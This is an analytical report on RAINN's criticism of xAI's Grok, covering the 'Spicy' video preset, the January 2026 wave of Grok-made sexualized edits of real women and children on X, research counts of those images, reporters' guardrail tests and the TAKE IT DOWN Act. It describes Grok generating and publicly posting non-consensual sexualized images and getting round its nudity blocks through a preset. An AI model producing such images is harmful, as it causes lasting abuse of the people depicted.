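# RAINN's criticism of xAI's Grok image generation and its "spicy" mode

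## What RAINN said about Grok, from August 2025 to 2026

RAINN, the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network, is an American nonprofit that works against sexual violence. In August 2025 it criticized the "Spicy" setting of Grok Imagine, an image and video generator from Elon Musk's company xAI, and predicted that the setting would lead to sexual abuse. It criticized Grok again in January 2026, after people on the social network X had used the chatbot to undress women and children in ordinary photos. RAINN was criticizing a different feature the second time, and its argument had changed.

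RAINN calls itself the largest anti-sexual violence organization in the United States. It lobbies for legislation and runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, which offers free, confidential support around the clock in English and Spanish. In 2024 RAINN urged Hawaii's governor to sign a bill extending the time limits for prosecuting sex crimes. That June it joined Senator Ted Cruz and two other advocacy groups at the press conference introducing the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Act, a federal law since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

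xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers posts from its own account on X, formerly Twitter. Musk controlled both companies in 2025. By November 2026 SpaceX owned them, as The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reported, and xAI had become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok Imagine came out in August 2025. It makes an image from a written description, or takes one that the user uploads, and can then animate it as a short video with sound. Users choose among four presets for the animation: Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. According to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's Grok Imagine Adds Spicy Mode for Generating Sexualised AI Content*, Spicy results ranged from figures in bikinis to full nudity. Insurance Journal's *Chatbot Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) put the permitted limit at partial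 nudity of adults, and noted that the service's rules prohibit pornography with real people's likenesses.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image or video that realistically shows a real person, and nudification is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear undressed. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is sexual imagery of minors, which US federal law prohibits. RAINN defines non-consensual intimate images (NCII) broadly, as sexual or intimate pictures that someone creates, shares or threatens to share without the clear consent of the person in them. All of this falls under what RAINN calls tech-enabled sexual abuse, which is any unwanted or exploitative sexual experience carried out through technology. Under these definitions, the abuse begins when someone makes the image, even if nobody else sees it.

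### The August 2025 statement

RAINN's first statement, *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, is undated and runs to fewer than 300 words. RAINN must have published it between 1 and 8 August 2025, because it quotes a test that the technology site The Verge ran that month, and an archived copy dates from 8 August.

RAINN first charges that the mode "allows any user to create nude images and commit tech-enabled sexual abuse." "Any user" overstated access at launch, when only paying subscribers could use the tool, according to the Free Press Journal. The phrase was much closer to the truth by 7 August, the day before the date of the archived copy. Consumer Federation of America (2025), a request for an investigation, cites a 9to5Mac report from that day that xAI had made the video generator free for everyone.

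The rest of the sentence groups nudity with abuse, though RAINN's own definitions separate them. Under those definitions, a nude image of an invented adult has no victim, because abuse requires a real person who did not consent. The charge of abuse therefore depends on how readily Grok Imagine undressed real people, a narrower question than whether it produced nudity.

The title also predicts that the setting "will lead to sexual abuse." RAINN attached no scale or date to this prediction, so a single case would make it true. The text connects the feature to a "growing problem of image-based sexual abuse" but gives no figure for the growth. By "image-based sexual abuse," RAINN means the use of real or generated pictures to harm someone.

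RAINN relied on one quoted passage as evidence. In it, Jess Weatherbed of The Verge reported that Grok Imagine had produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift on first use, without a request for nudity. Weatherbed contrasted it with Google's Veo and OpenAI's Sora, video generators with safeguards against such material. RAINN offered no test of its own, survivor's account or count of images. This single documented instance is good evidence that the tool could produce such videos, but weak evidence of how often it did so or what happened to people less famous than Swift.

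RAINN wrote that the TAKE IT DOWN Act "requires tech platforms to remove such content within 48 hours" and added, "Apparently, Grok didn't get the memo." The joke clearly implies that xAI was ignoring the law, but the quoted test does not support that. Weatherbed described a tool that made a video. The 48-hour rule concerns platforms that leave an image online after a valid removal request, and RAINN cited no request that X had refused. RAINN also did not mention that platforms had until 19 May 2026 to comply with this part of the Act.

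In the closing appeal, Megan Cutter, RAINN's chief of victim services, described the emotional harm of such images, said that the Act gave survivors "a real path to justice", and warned that "laws only matter if platforms use them." Cutter asked every technology company to honor the mandate. At this stage, RAINN sought the removal of images after they had been created. It did not ask xAI to withdraw the preset or to change what the model does with a photo of a real person.

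RAINN later described its August 2025 statement in stronger terms. On a web page about AI and sexual abuse that it put up after its January 2026 statement, RAINN summarizes the August statement as a warning that the feature "violates the Take It Down Act." The August statement, which was still online with its original wording in June 2026, does not reach that legal conclusion or argue for it.

### January 2026: women and children in ordinary photos

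The second round arose from photo editing on X, which did not require the Spicy video preset. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that the wave of images began soon after X added an image and video-altering feature in late December 2025. Users discovered that they could ask Grok to undress people without their consent. Grok replied from its public account, so the results appeared on X. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that users flooded the account with requests to alter real photos of women and children, and estimate that there were at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.

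In early January, Grok's account posted an admission of "isolated cases" in which users had received images of minors in minimal clothing. In CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors*, Stefan Turkheimer, RAINN's vice president of public policy, objected that the word "isolated" was "minimizing the impact" and that "nothing on the internet is isolated." Turkheimer said survivors describe abuse that feels as if it will never end, because every phone notification may be someone asking whether the picture shows them. This is a fair point about harm, since a few images can do lasting damage if people keep sharing them, but it does not establish how many images there were. Turkheimer also attributed the word "isolated" to xAI, but it came from the post in the chatbot's name, and the company's own reply to CBS News was "Legacy Media Lies."

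RAINN issued its formal *Statement on Use of xAI's Grok To Produce Child Sexual Abuse Material* on 7 January. It blamed the images on xAI's "repeated failures to implement basic safeguards" against AI-generated non-consensual images, particularly of children. This is a factual claim about cause, and is much more specific than any accusation in the August text. RAINN did not say which safeguards were missing or which earlier failures it meant, although the Swift videos are an obvious candidate.

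The statement also calls "the creation and dissemination of these images" sexual violence. This follows from RAINN's definitions and expresses a moral judgment, which someone could share while believing that making a given image broke no law. The statement's wording on the law varies. The subtitle calls the abuse "potentially criminal under existing law." The body reserves "criminal" for any CSAM that Grok created. Turkheimer, quoted later, says without that limit that the damage Grok does to "young women and girls is criminal." The body's wording is the most careful, since the case for illegality is clearest where the images sexualize minors. Even there, RAINN was using "CSAM" more broadly than it does elsewhere. Its *Get the Facts About CSAM* describes such material as "records of real children being sexually abused", and an AI-altered photo of a clothed child is not such a record, although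 the child is real.

RAINN's January statement focused on different victims and a different remedy than its August one. It did not mention Taylor Swift, the only example in August, and described the victims as "primarily women and children." It mentioned the TAKE IT DOWN Act only once, when Turkheimer said it had passed nine months earlier (it had been law for less than eight), and no longer mentioned the 48-hour rule. RAINN instead objected that xAI had let Grok make the images at all. It also rejected in advance any attempt by companies to describe the harm as "a product malfunction", and Turkheimer promised to hold them accountable but did not say how.

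### From passive publisher to participant

Sandi Johnson, RAINN's senior legislative policy counsel, explained this shift in interviews. She told Politico, in a remark that RAINN reproduces, that X had been "a passive publisher" of material its users made, but that with the addition of Grok "they are co-conspirators in this." Before Grok, users had to make fake nudes elsewhere, and X became involved only when they posted them. Once Grok was on the platform, Musk's companies supplied the model that made the image, the account that posted it and the network that spread it.

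Johnson also argued in Vox on 9 January 2026 that technology companies should be held responsible, like anyone else, for ignoring harm "that they are actively contributing to". A translated copy of the article, 112.ua's *Grok's artificial intelligence creates thousands of deepfakes every day*, includes Johnson's view that what a chatbot will and will not do reflects deliberate decisions by the company that deploys it. There, Johnson also criticized Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, as a financial shield for companies unwilling to moderate, and said that even a single deepfake does irreparable harm. If that is right, a platform that meets a 48-hour deadline still acts too late for the person in the picture, and prevention has to happen inside the generator.

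The same article explains how X differed from earlier nudification apps. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, pointed out that users of those apps usually upload a photo, download the result and send it through another service. Grok on X removed almost all of these steps, each of which gives a regulator or an app store a chance to intervene.

The term "co-conspirators" goes further than this reasoning supports. A criminal conspiracy requires an agreement to commit an offense, and Johnson's published remarks offer no evidence of one, so the word is better read as a figure of speech. The underlying argument does not depend on it. The argument rests on the claim that the company decided what its model would refuse, which can be checked against the facts. Whether a court would then treat xAI as the maker of the images is a legal question.

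In *AI Didn't Invent Sexual Abuse*, RAINN's chief technology officer, Bondurant, argues that design choices shape behavior, and that features which reduce friction or increase anonymity predictably increase abuse. He rejects the view that AI is a neutral tool which some people misuse. A similar argument could be made in xAI's defense, since users wrote the requests and the company's rules forbade the worst of them. Bondurant says Grok is both creator and distributor, so "we cannot separate creation from accountability." He supports his argument with historical examples, from AOL chat rooms to file-sharing sites. These make the pattern plausible, but they do not measure how much abuse a given safeguard would have prevented. He also rejects the idea that public backlash and market pressure will correct the problem, because survivors are harmed long before a market reacts. He concludes that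 companies should treat safety as a core requirement of design.

Cutter was more cautious in a remark to Rolling Stone that RAINN also reproduces. Cutter said that abuse and sexual violence are not new, but that the tool is new and allows proliferation "at a scale that I don't think we've seen before."

### The page on "spicy" AI and its five demands

RAINN gives its fullest account of why such features are dangerous on the same web page. It argues that releasing "spicy" features weakens guardrails in practice, whatever companies promise in their marketing. An AI system does not understand consent unless its developers design it to respect limits. Loosening those limits to allow crude jokes or explicit language can also let through degrading content and non-consensual scenarios. A company may still prohibit abuse in its rules, but users will find it easier to push the system into it, "intentionally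 or not."

Much of the page is about conversation more than pictures. RAINN worries about chatbots that mimic trust, engage in dialogue resembling grooming, and talk to thousands of people at once without tiring. It adds that technology that normalizes harmful behavior can shape attitudes and actions offline. These are predictions, and RAINN words most of them that way, saying that systems "may be more likely to" do these things. It cites no study for them. They apply to Grok as a chatbot with a permissive style, and only partly to a video preset or a photo editor.

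RAINN says responsible AI systems should enforce clear boundaries around sexual content and consent, interrupt exchanges that resemble grooming, and by default put preventing harm ahead of maximizing engagement. It also says that safeguards should be transparent and hard to bypass, and that developers should involve survivor-informed expertise from the start.

The first and fourth demands apply most directly to the images of January 2026. None of the five bans adult content as such, so a generator that made erotic images of invented adults but reliably refused to undress real people could arguably satisfy them. RAINN does not say on the page how often a safeguard may fail before it counts as easy to bypass, or who should check, so a company could claim to meet all five demands without changing much.

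In early December 2026, less than two weeks after Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX over Grok's images, RAINN still had the January statement at the top of this page. The page listed no newer statement on Grok and named no other company's AI model.

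## What tests and counts of Grok's output show

RAINN based its August 2025 statement on one reporter's test. Other newsrooms tested the same tool that week. After the wave of images on X in January 2026, researchers counted what Grok had posted there. Press reports often treat the Spicy preset and the photo editing on X as one feature, but the evidence about each is different.

### The Spicy preset in August 2025

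Jess Weatherbed described the Taylor Swift test in full in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). Weatherbed asked Grok Imagine for pictures of Swift at a music festival and received more than 30, then opened one in which Swift was dressed, chose Spicy from the menu and confirmed a year of birth. The video showed an imperfect but recognizable likeness of Swift undressing and dancing topless.

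Weatherbed also found limits, which RAINN did not mention. Direct requests for nude pictures, of Swift or anyone else, produced blank squares. Spicy did not always produce nudity, and some of the Swift videos were merely suggestive, though in several she lost most of her clothing. The generator made realistic pictures of children on request, but when Weatherbed applied Spicy to them, it added only ordinary movement. Access required an iPhone and a $30-a-month subscription. xAI had evidently blocked nudity when a user typed a request but allowed it when the user picked a preset, so a user could get a topless video of Swift without asking for nudity.

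Much of the later coverage, including Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025), repeats this test and is not separate evidence. Gizmodo and Deadline ran their own tests. *From Taylor to Scarlett* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Gizmodo's Spicy videos of women were often topless or fully nude even when the request had not called for it. Men such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Barack Obama were undressed far less, even when the wording was identical. Firstpost reported that some of Gizmodo's attempts came back blurred or with a "video moderated" notice. In Deadline's tests, one video showed the actress Scarlett Johansson exposing her underwear on a red carpet, but the tool blocked other attempts.

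Three newsrooms got sexualized videos of real women within days of the launch, so Weatherbed's result was not an isolated case. Gizmodo's comparison is the most informative of the three because it kept the request the same and changed only the person. Ordinary users reported more trouble, finding nudity "slightly tricky" but not impossible to get, according to PetaPixel's *xAI’s Grok AI Lets Users Create ‘Spicy’ NSFW Images and Videos* (2025). Because reporters chose the celebrities and described results with words like "frequently" and "sometimes" instead of rates, the tests cannot show how often the preset undressed someone across the 34 million images that Musk said users had made in the first days.

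They also don't show how the preset could be used against someone who was not famous. The Consumer Federation of America looked at this on 11 August and found that Grok Imagine did not offer Spicy for photos that users had uploaded. It still made nude videos from pictures it had generated, and a user could make those pictures resemble a particular person. A name was enough to depict a celebrity, but the obvious way to depict a classmate or colleague was to upload a photo, and xAI did not allow Spicy for uploads.

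Even after the video generator became free, users could not apply Spicy to a photo of anyone they liked, which further qualifies RAINN's phrase "any user." The federation warned that xAI could remove this restriction at any moment, which would release "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes." Its forecast was more exact than RAINN's, and such deepfakes did appear in large numbers four months later, through a different feature.

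### Photo editing on X

In late December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit any image posted on the platform with one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) reports that use surged from 29 December. The editing tool worked on the photos that the federation had found in August could not be used with Spicy, and Grok posted the results publicly, often directly under the original. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the tool was free, with daily limits, until 9 January.

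For *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 X posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95 percent were replies to other posts, and in 97.5 percent of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. These figures cover every use of Grok, including questions about the news, but only some of the posts, about a quarter or more, asked for an image. A later AI Forensics policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), wrongly describes all 50,000 as requests for images. The data do not show how many of the people who called Grok into others' threads wanted someone undressed.

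On X, the typical sexualized image Grok produced showed an ordinary person in a bikini or underwear, and only 6 percent of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed public figures. Grok Imagine, on xAI's website and app, produced what AI Forensics called "vastly more explicit" images and videos, including full nudity and sexual acts. These stayed private unless the user shared them.

People were using Grok to undress women in photos about three months before Spicy existed. Emanuel Maiberg of 404 Media wrote in May 2025 about Grok removing women's clothes publicly on X, in an article cited by *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images. Some reports nevertheless present the photo editing as an outgrowth of Spicy. Fortune (2026) wrote that the problem emerged after the launch of Grok Imagine and then grew rapidly in December. Euronews (2026) went further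 and described the generator with the Spicy mode as the feature that people had used to undress women.

### Three counts of the images on X

Researchers and reporters made three separate estimates of how much sexualized material Grok posted on X around the new year. All three used AI models to sort the images, and people checked some of the results.

Bouchaud gathered 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users and used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each showed a person, how old the person looked and what they were wearing. Conger and colleagues, at The New York Times, got the total number of images from the analytics company Tweet Binder, then ran 525,000 of the images through one model that detected women and another that detected sexual content. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from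 the 4.6 million images Grok made during the period it studied and scaled up the result to the full set.

| Count | Images examined | Dates | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53%, with no estimated total |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Total covers 31 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
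| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Realistic images of anyone in a sexual pose or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, or with sexual fluids | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

The two totals differ by 1.2 million. Applying the center's 65 percent to the 4.4 million images from the Times's nine days gives about 2.9 million, so the center's two extra days explain only about 0.1 million of the difference. The other 1.1 million comes mostly from what each group counted. The Times counted only women and described its estimate as conservative, while the center also counted men and children and treated all swimwear as sexualized.

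The choice of dates would matter far more if the period began earlier. In the nine days before 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, Grok posted only 311,762 images. Even if 65 percent of those had been sexualized, that would be about 200,000 images, or a fifteenth of the center's total. Bouchaud's 53 percent comes from a period mostly before the surge, so multiplying it by the January totals would mix two phases.

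The figures for children need more care. In Bouchaud's sample, 2 percent of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing. AI Forensics' brief changed this to "under 18", though a footnote warns that the people were not necessarily in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, 0.15 percent of the sample. The center found 101 sexualized images of children among its 20,000, about 0.5 percent, and scaled this up to an estimate of 23,338 over 11 days. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. For the center's 65 percent figure, sampling error is less than one percentage point.

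None of the three counts measured consent. The center did not examine the requests or the original photos, and it said it could not tell how many images were edits of real photos, started from pictures that were already sexualized, or showed people who had not consented. Its count of three million images could therefore include an invented woman in a swimsuit or an adult's edit of their own photo, neither of which is abuse.

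Later accounts left out this limitation. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, calls all three million images non-consensual. 41NBC's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI under fire over deepfake image abuse* makes the same mistake with Bouchaud's 53 percent. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* attributes a figure of "almost two million" images of women to the center, but that figure appears to come from the Times.

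In a smaller study, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin analyzed roughly 500 posts and classed nearly three-quarters as requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, according to The Guardian. The sample is too small to apply that share to the millions of images, and it may not resemble the rest, but it makes it unlikely that only a small fraction were non-consensual. If only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images came from a real woman's photo without permission, that would be 180,000 in nine days. For comparison, Conger and colleagues noted that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023.

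### Tests after xAI's restrictions

X limited image generation to paying users around 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. Most of that fall must have come before the clothing restriction could take effect, so the payment requirement or some unannounced filter probably caused it. AI Forensics also analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok on xAI's own site and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Its brief does not explain how the organization selected the conversations, so this finding is weak evidence of typical use.

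Reuters ran the most systematic test, which Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reprints. Nine reporters submitted fully clothed photos of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Using their own photos let them test how Grok handled a stated lack of consent without harming an outsider. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts. Of those 45 cases, the reporters had said in 31 that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 that they would use the picture to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok produced sexualized images in 29 of 43 attempts. The rate fell from 82 to 67 percent, but with so few attempts the drop could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time.

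Reuters found that Grok would sexualize a real person against their stated wishes, but it did not request or receive full nudity, so its results don't show whether Grok would produce the most explicit material. Three other companies' systems blocked what Grok allowed, so the necessary safeguards existed, which supports RAINN's argument that companies choose what their models refuse.

A male reporter at The Verge tested Grok on his own photos early in 2026. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) reports that Grok removed his clothing, put him in sexual poses and rarely refused. He could do this for free in the app, on the website and in the chat window on X, and the website did not require an account. The test shows that several free routes remained open despite the payment requirement for Grok's public account. It cannot show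 that xAI protected women better than men, because it used only one man's photos, and Reuters' reporters included three women.

Later checks suggest that the filters improved but still had gaps. NBC News reported in April on continuing sexualized deepfakes, and X's safety team replied that it prohibited users from undressing real people with its tools. In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualized images and videos of celebrities and a politician, made without their consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarizes the review. The site does not show when a user made an item, so WIRED could not date everything it found, although some of the material had appeared on X only days earlier. Most creations stay private, so these links are a poor basis for estimating the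 total. When WIRED tried the problematic requests on other systems, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude blocked them, while Gemini rejected one and fulfilled another.

The researchers WIRED consulted thought that filters added since January had reduced Grok's undressing of real people, and such images had become noticeably rarer on X. Users on deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. Their complaints are indirect but fairly persuasive evidence, because these users had strong reason to look for ways around the filters.

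### Survivors' accounts

Individual cases show effects on the people pictured that a count of images does not measure. *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes Julie Yukari, who posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat. X users asked Grok to undress her, and within hours AI-generated nude images of her had spread across the site. On 5 January, another woman wrote about a sexualized picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, told NBC News that she had seen numerous explicit images of herself and had asked Grok to stop making them. She sued xAI in January. In its June review, WIRED still found a Grok Imagine video on X that showed her dancing in a bikini.

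Bouchaud documented a similar pattern among teenagers. They posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and male users then asked in the replies for sexualized or degrading versions. In the thread Bouchaud quotes, Grok produced every version they requested.

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images stayed available at their direct web addresses even after X had removed the posts. These findings support what RAINN's Stefan Turkheimer said about abuse that feels as if it will never end. Spider's Web's *Musk ma poważny problem. Grok przerabiał zdjęcia, posypały się pozwy* (2026) reports that by November, people were suing over ordinary photos of them that others had altered with Grok.

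These accounts establish that real people suffered, which no classifier could have shown, but they cannot show how many. People who never learn that a picture exists cannot report it, and many who do will not want to talk to a journalist.

### Whether RAINN's prediction came true

The abuse that RAINN predicted has since occurred with Grok as a whole. In July 2026, xAI itself sued a man over sexualized images of adults and children that he had made with Grok, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*.

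There is less evidence about Spicy, the setting that RAINN named. The closest is WIRED's June findings, which cover sexualized images and videos of real women made with Grok Imagine. These are abuse by RAINN's definition, and its prediction was worded loosely enough that a few cases confirm it. But WIRED did not report whether users had chosen Spicy or had only typed a description, and most of the women were famous.

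The January wave is weaker evidence that the Spicy preset caused abuse than it appears. The victims were mostly ordinary people, and users targeted them with Grok's editing tool on X. Users had been undressing women with Grok on X before the preset existed, so the wave could have happened without it. A looser link is plausible, because xAI was both willing to sell a Spicy button and slow to block the undressing of strangers. The preset would then be a warning sign about xAI's priorities, not the cause of what happened on X. Measuring how much abuse the preset caused would require xAI's records of which setting users chose and whose likeness they applied it to.

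## What the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers and how it has been enforced

Whether Grok's Spicy feature "violates the Take It Down Act," as RAINN later said, depends on the Act's wording. The Act's ban on publishing and its removal duty do not prohibit making an image. The ban took effect when President Trump signed the law on 19 May 2025, and the removal duty took effect a year later.

### The crime of publishing

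The statute itself, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), makes it unlawful for "any person" to use an online service to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable individual, whether the image is real or forged. For a forged image of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

- the person shown did not consent to its publication
- that person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting
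- it is not a matter of public concern
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

The harm can be psychological, financial or reputational, and the maximum prison sentence is two years. Threatening to publish a forgery in order to intimidate or extort someone is a separate offense, even if the forgery is never published.

If the person shown is a minor, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence rises to three years. The Act excludes images that already count as child pornography under older federal law. Turning a photo of a real child into such an image has been a federal crime for 30 years, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford told Hendrix in *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (2026). That older law is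 therefore the main legal basis for RAINN's January 2026 statement that any CSAM made by Grok was criminal.

Most questions about Grok depend on two definitions in the Act. The first is "intimate visual depiction," a term taken from a 2022 federal law. It includes images of uncovered genitals, the pubic area, the anus or women's nipples (Padilla, *Will Musk's Grok Be Held Accountable for Flood of Sexualized, Fake Images*, 2026), as well as sexually explicit conduct (Congressional Research Service, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025). Some images without nudity also qualify. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who drafted the model for many such laws, told Spitfire News in *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* that she had insisted on including images of semen on a person because harassers so often made them.

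The second is "digital forgery," an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person that someone created or altered with software, including AI. The depiction must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" to a reasonable person viewing it as a whole. A drawing or an obvious fake does not meet this standard, even if it is humiliating.

### The removal duty

The removal duty applies to any "covered platform," meaning a website or app that is open to the public and exists mainly for users to post their own material, or one that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images. X clearly qualifies. Grok's own website and app are harder to classify because they mainly generate material for the user, although people can share the results through public links.

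To have an image removed, the person shown, or an authorized representative, must send a signed written request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and to make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies." This applies no matter who made or posted the image, so X must act on a valid request about a post from Grok's account. But an AI tool can make many variations of one photo, and a variation is not an identical copy, so the victim has to find each one and send another request.

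There is also some doubt about whether the removal duty covers AI images. The criminal part of the Act refers to both intimate visual depictions and digital forgeries, while the removal part refers only to intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could infer that Congress meant to leave forgeries out, but it also gives the opposing argument that the Act defines a forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction. The argument for including forgeries is more convincing, since it follows the Act's own definition and a law with "Deepfakes" in its full title would otherwise give people shown in deepfakes no right to have them removed.

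### RAINN's work for the Act

RAINN (2025) said it had championed the bill since its introduction. It joined Cruz at the press conference in June 2024 and supported the bill in committee that September. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and again in February 2025, and the House passed it on 28 April. RAINN credited Melania Trump's endorsement with persuading the House to take up the bill.

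After the bill became law, RAINN asked companies not to take the full year Congress had given them. In *TAKE IT DOWN Is Now Law. Survivors Can't Wait*, it challenged major platforms, including X, to offer clear removal tools by 4 July 2025, block reposts and duplicates, and account for how they handled reports. The Act does not require platforms to block reposts in advance.

This appeal shows that RAINN knew about the grace period when it wrote in August that Grok "didn't get the memo" about the 48-hour rule. RAINN could fairly have criticized X for ignoring its voluntary deadline. In June 2025, Spitfire News reported that X had no dedicated removal system for such images, only its ordinary form for reporting rule violations. But RAINN's August statement mentioned only the legal requirement.

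It is unclear whether X endorsed the bill. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, attended the signing ceremony, where Trump told her she was doing a "great job," but her attendance does not prove that X endorsed it. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the companies the Act regulates supported it, but does not name X.

### Three cases

The table applies the Act to three kinds of image from the Grok controversy, on the dates when they appeared.

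| Image | Published? | Meets the definition? | Who published it? | Removal duty in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topless video of a celebrity that stays in the user's app, August 2025 | Almost certainly not | Yes, if realistic enough | Nobody | No |
| The same video posted on X, August 2025 | Yes | Yes, if realistic enough | The user | No |
| Bikini edit posted by Grok's account, January 2026 | Yes | Usually not | Unsettled | No |

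The Act does not define "publish." The Congressional Research Service expects a court to start from the word's ordinary meaning, to make something generally known. On that reading, sending an image to one other person might not count as publishing. One federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly to include Twitter's direct messages, though it was applying a different part of the same communications law. A prosecutor might use that interpretation to argue that xAI published the private video by delivering it to the user who requested it. This argument seems weak because nobody else received the video.

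A lack of realism could also be an obstacle. The likeness of Taylor Swift in The Verge's test was recognizable but imperfect, and a defendant could argue that a reasonable viewer would have known it was fake. This defense will get weaker as video generators improve.

A user who posts the video on X is the obvious publisher and could face prosecution. The Act's criminal provisions apply to "any person," a term that in US law normally includes companies, although an article in Ms. Magazine states that they apply only to individuals who post such content, and not to platforms. Section 230 offers no protection against federal criminal charges. The Act provides a defense for those who merely give access to a network, but not if they own or control the network involved in the violation. Prosecutors would still have to prove that X published the video "knowingly," which usually requires actual awareness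 of what the material is. That would be difficult for a post that nobody had reported, and easier if X had left it up after repeated complaints.

The main obstacle to applying the Act to the bikini edits is its definition. Alexandra Yelderman, a law professor quoted in Illinois Tech's *Undressing the Law*, thought that bikini pictures and other merely suggestive material would not seem to count. Pfefferkorn's comments that month varied. Padilla reports that Pfefferkorn thought many of the skimpy bikini pictures could be illegal. But she told Patel (2026), in the interview *Why nobody's stopping Grok*, that the definition "by and large requires nudity," so bikini images might not qualify. The two comments are easier to reconcile if they concern different pictures. An ordinary bikini picture does not show what the definition covers, but users had also asked Grok for transparent swimwear and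 for little more than string, and some of those edits may have shown it.

Most of the sexualized images that researchers counted on X showed people in underwear or swimwear, so the Act probably did not cover them, even when the person shown had not agreed to the edit.

### Who published Grok's posts

Sandi Johnson of RAINN argued that Grok had turned X from a "passive publisher" into a participant. Franks took a similar view in The Politic's *Undressed by Algorithm*, which describes Grok as a co-creator of the images users request. This argument matters most in civil cases, because Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped create. In a criminal case under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, prosecutors would have to show who published the image and what the publisher knew.

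Grok's account made the posts, but Grok is software. In June 2025, before the January wave, Franks saw a plausible case for prosecuting Grok under the Act if a court would treat it as a person, but warned that this would be "complicated." Charging the company that runs the account would avoid that problem, but the question of what the company knew would remain. *Grok is undressing children* (Field, 2026) quotes John Langford, a lawyer who teaches at Yale, as saying that the mental element of these crimes raises "really hard questions" about holding Grok or xAI liable. By early January, xAI knew in general what its chatbot was doing, but a prosecutor would probably need evidence that someone at the company knew about particular images or had deliberately avoided finding out. Cases involving minors would be even harder under this Act, because the publisher must have a specific abusive or sexual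 purpose, and harm alone is not enough.

Musk put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Pfefferkorn told Field that the companies' own liability was "uncharted territory."

Pfefferkorn's reading is compatible with Johnson's argument, because Johnson addresses who is responsible for an image, while Pfefferkorn doubts whether the Act covers the bikini pictures at all. A court could accept everything Johnson said about X and still find that an ordinary bikini edit was lawful under the Act.

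### Whether the feature violated the Act in August 2025

RAINN's later summary was wrong because the Spicy preset generated videos, while the Act prohibits publishing them. A user who posted a realistic topless video of Swift could have committed a crime, but RAINN did not cite such a post, and it would not have made the preset itself illegal. X also could not have broken the 48-hour rule, which did not take effect until nine months later.

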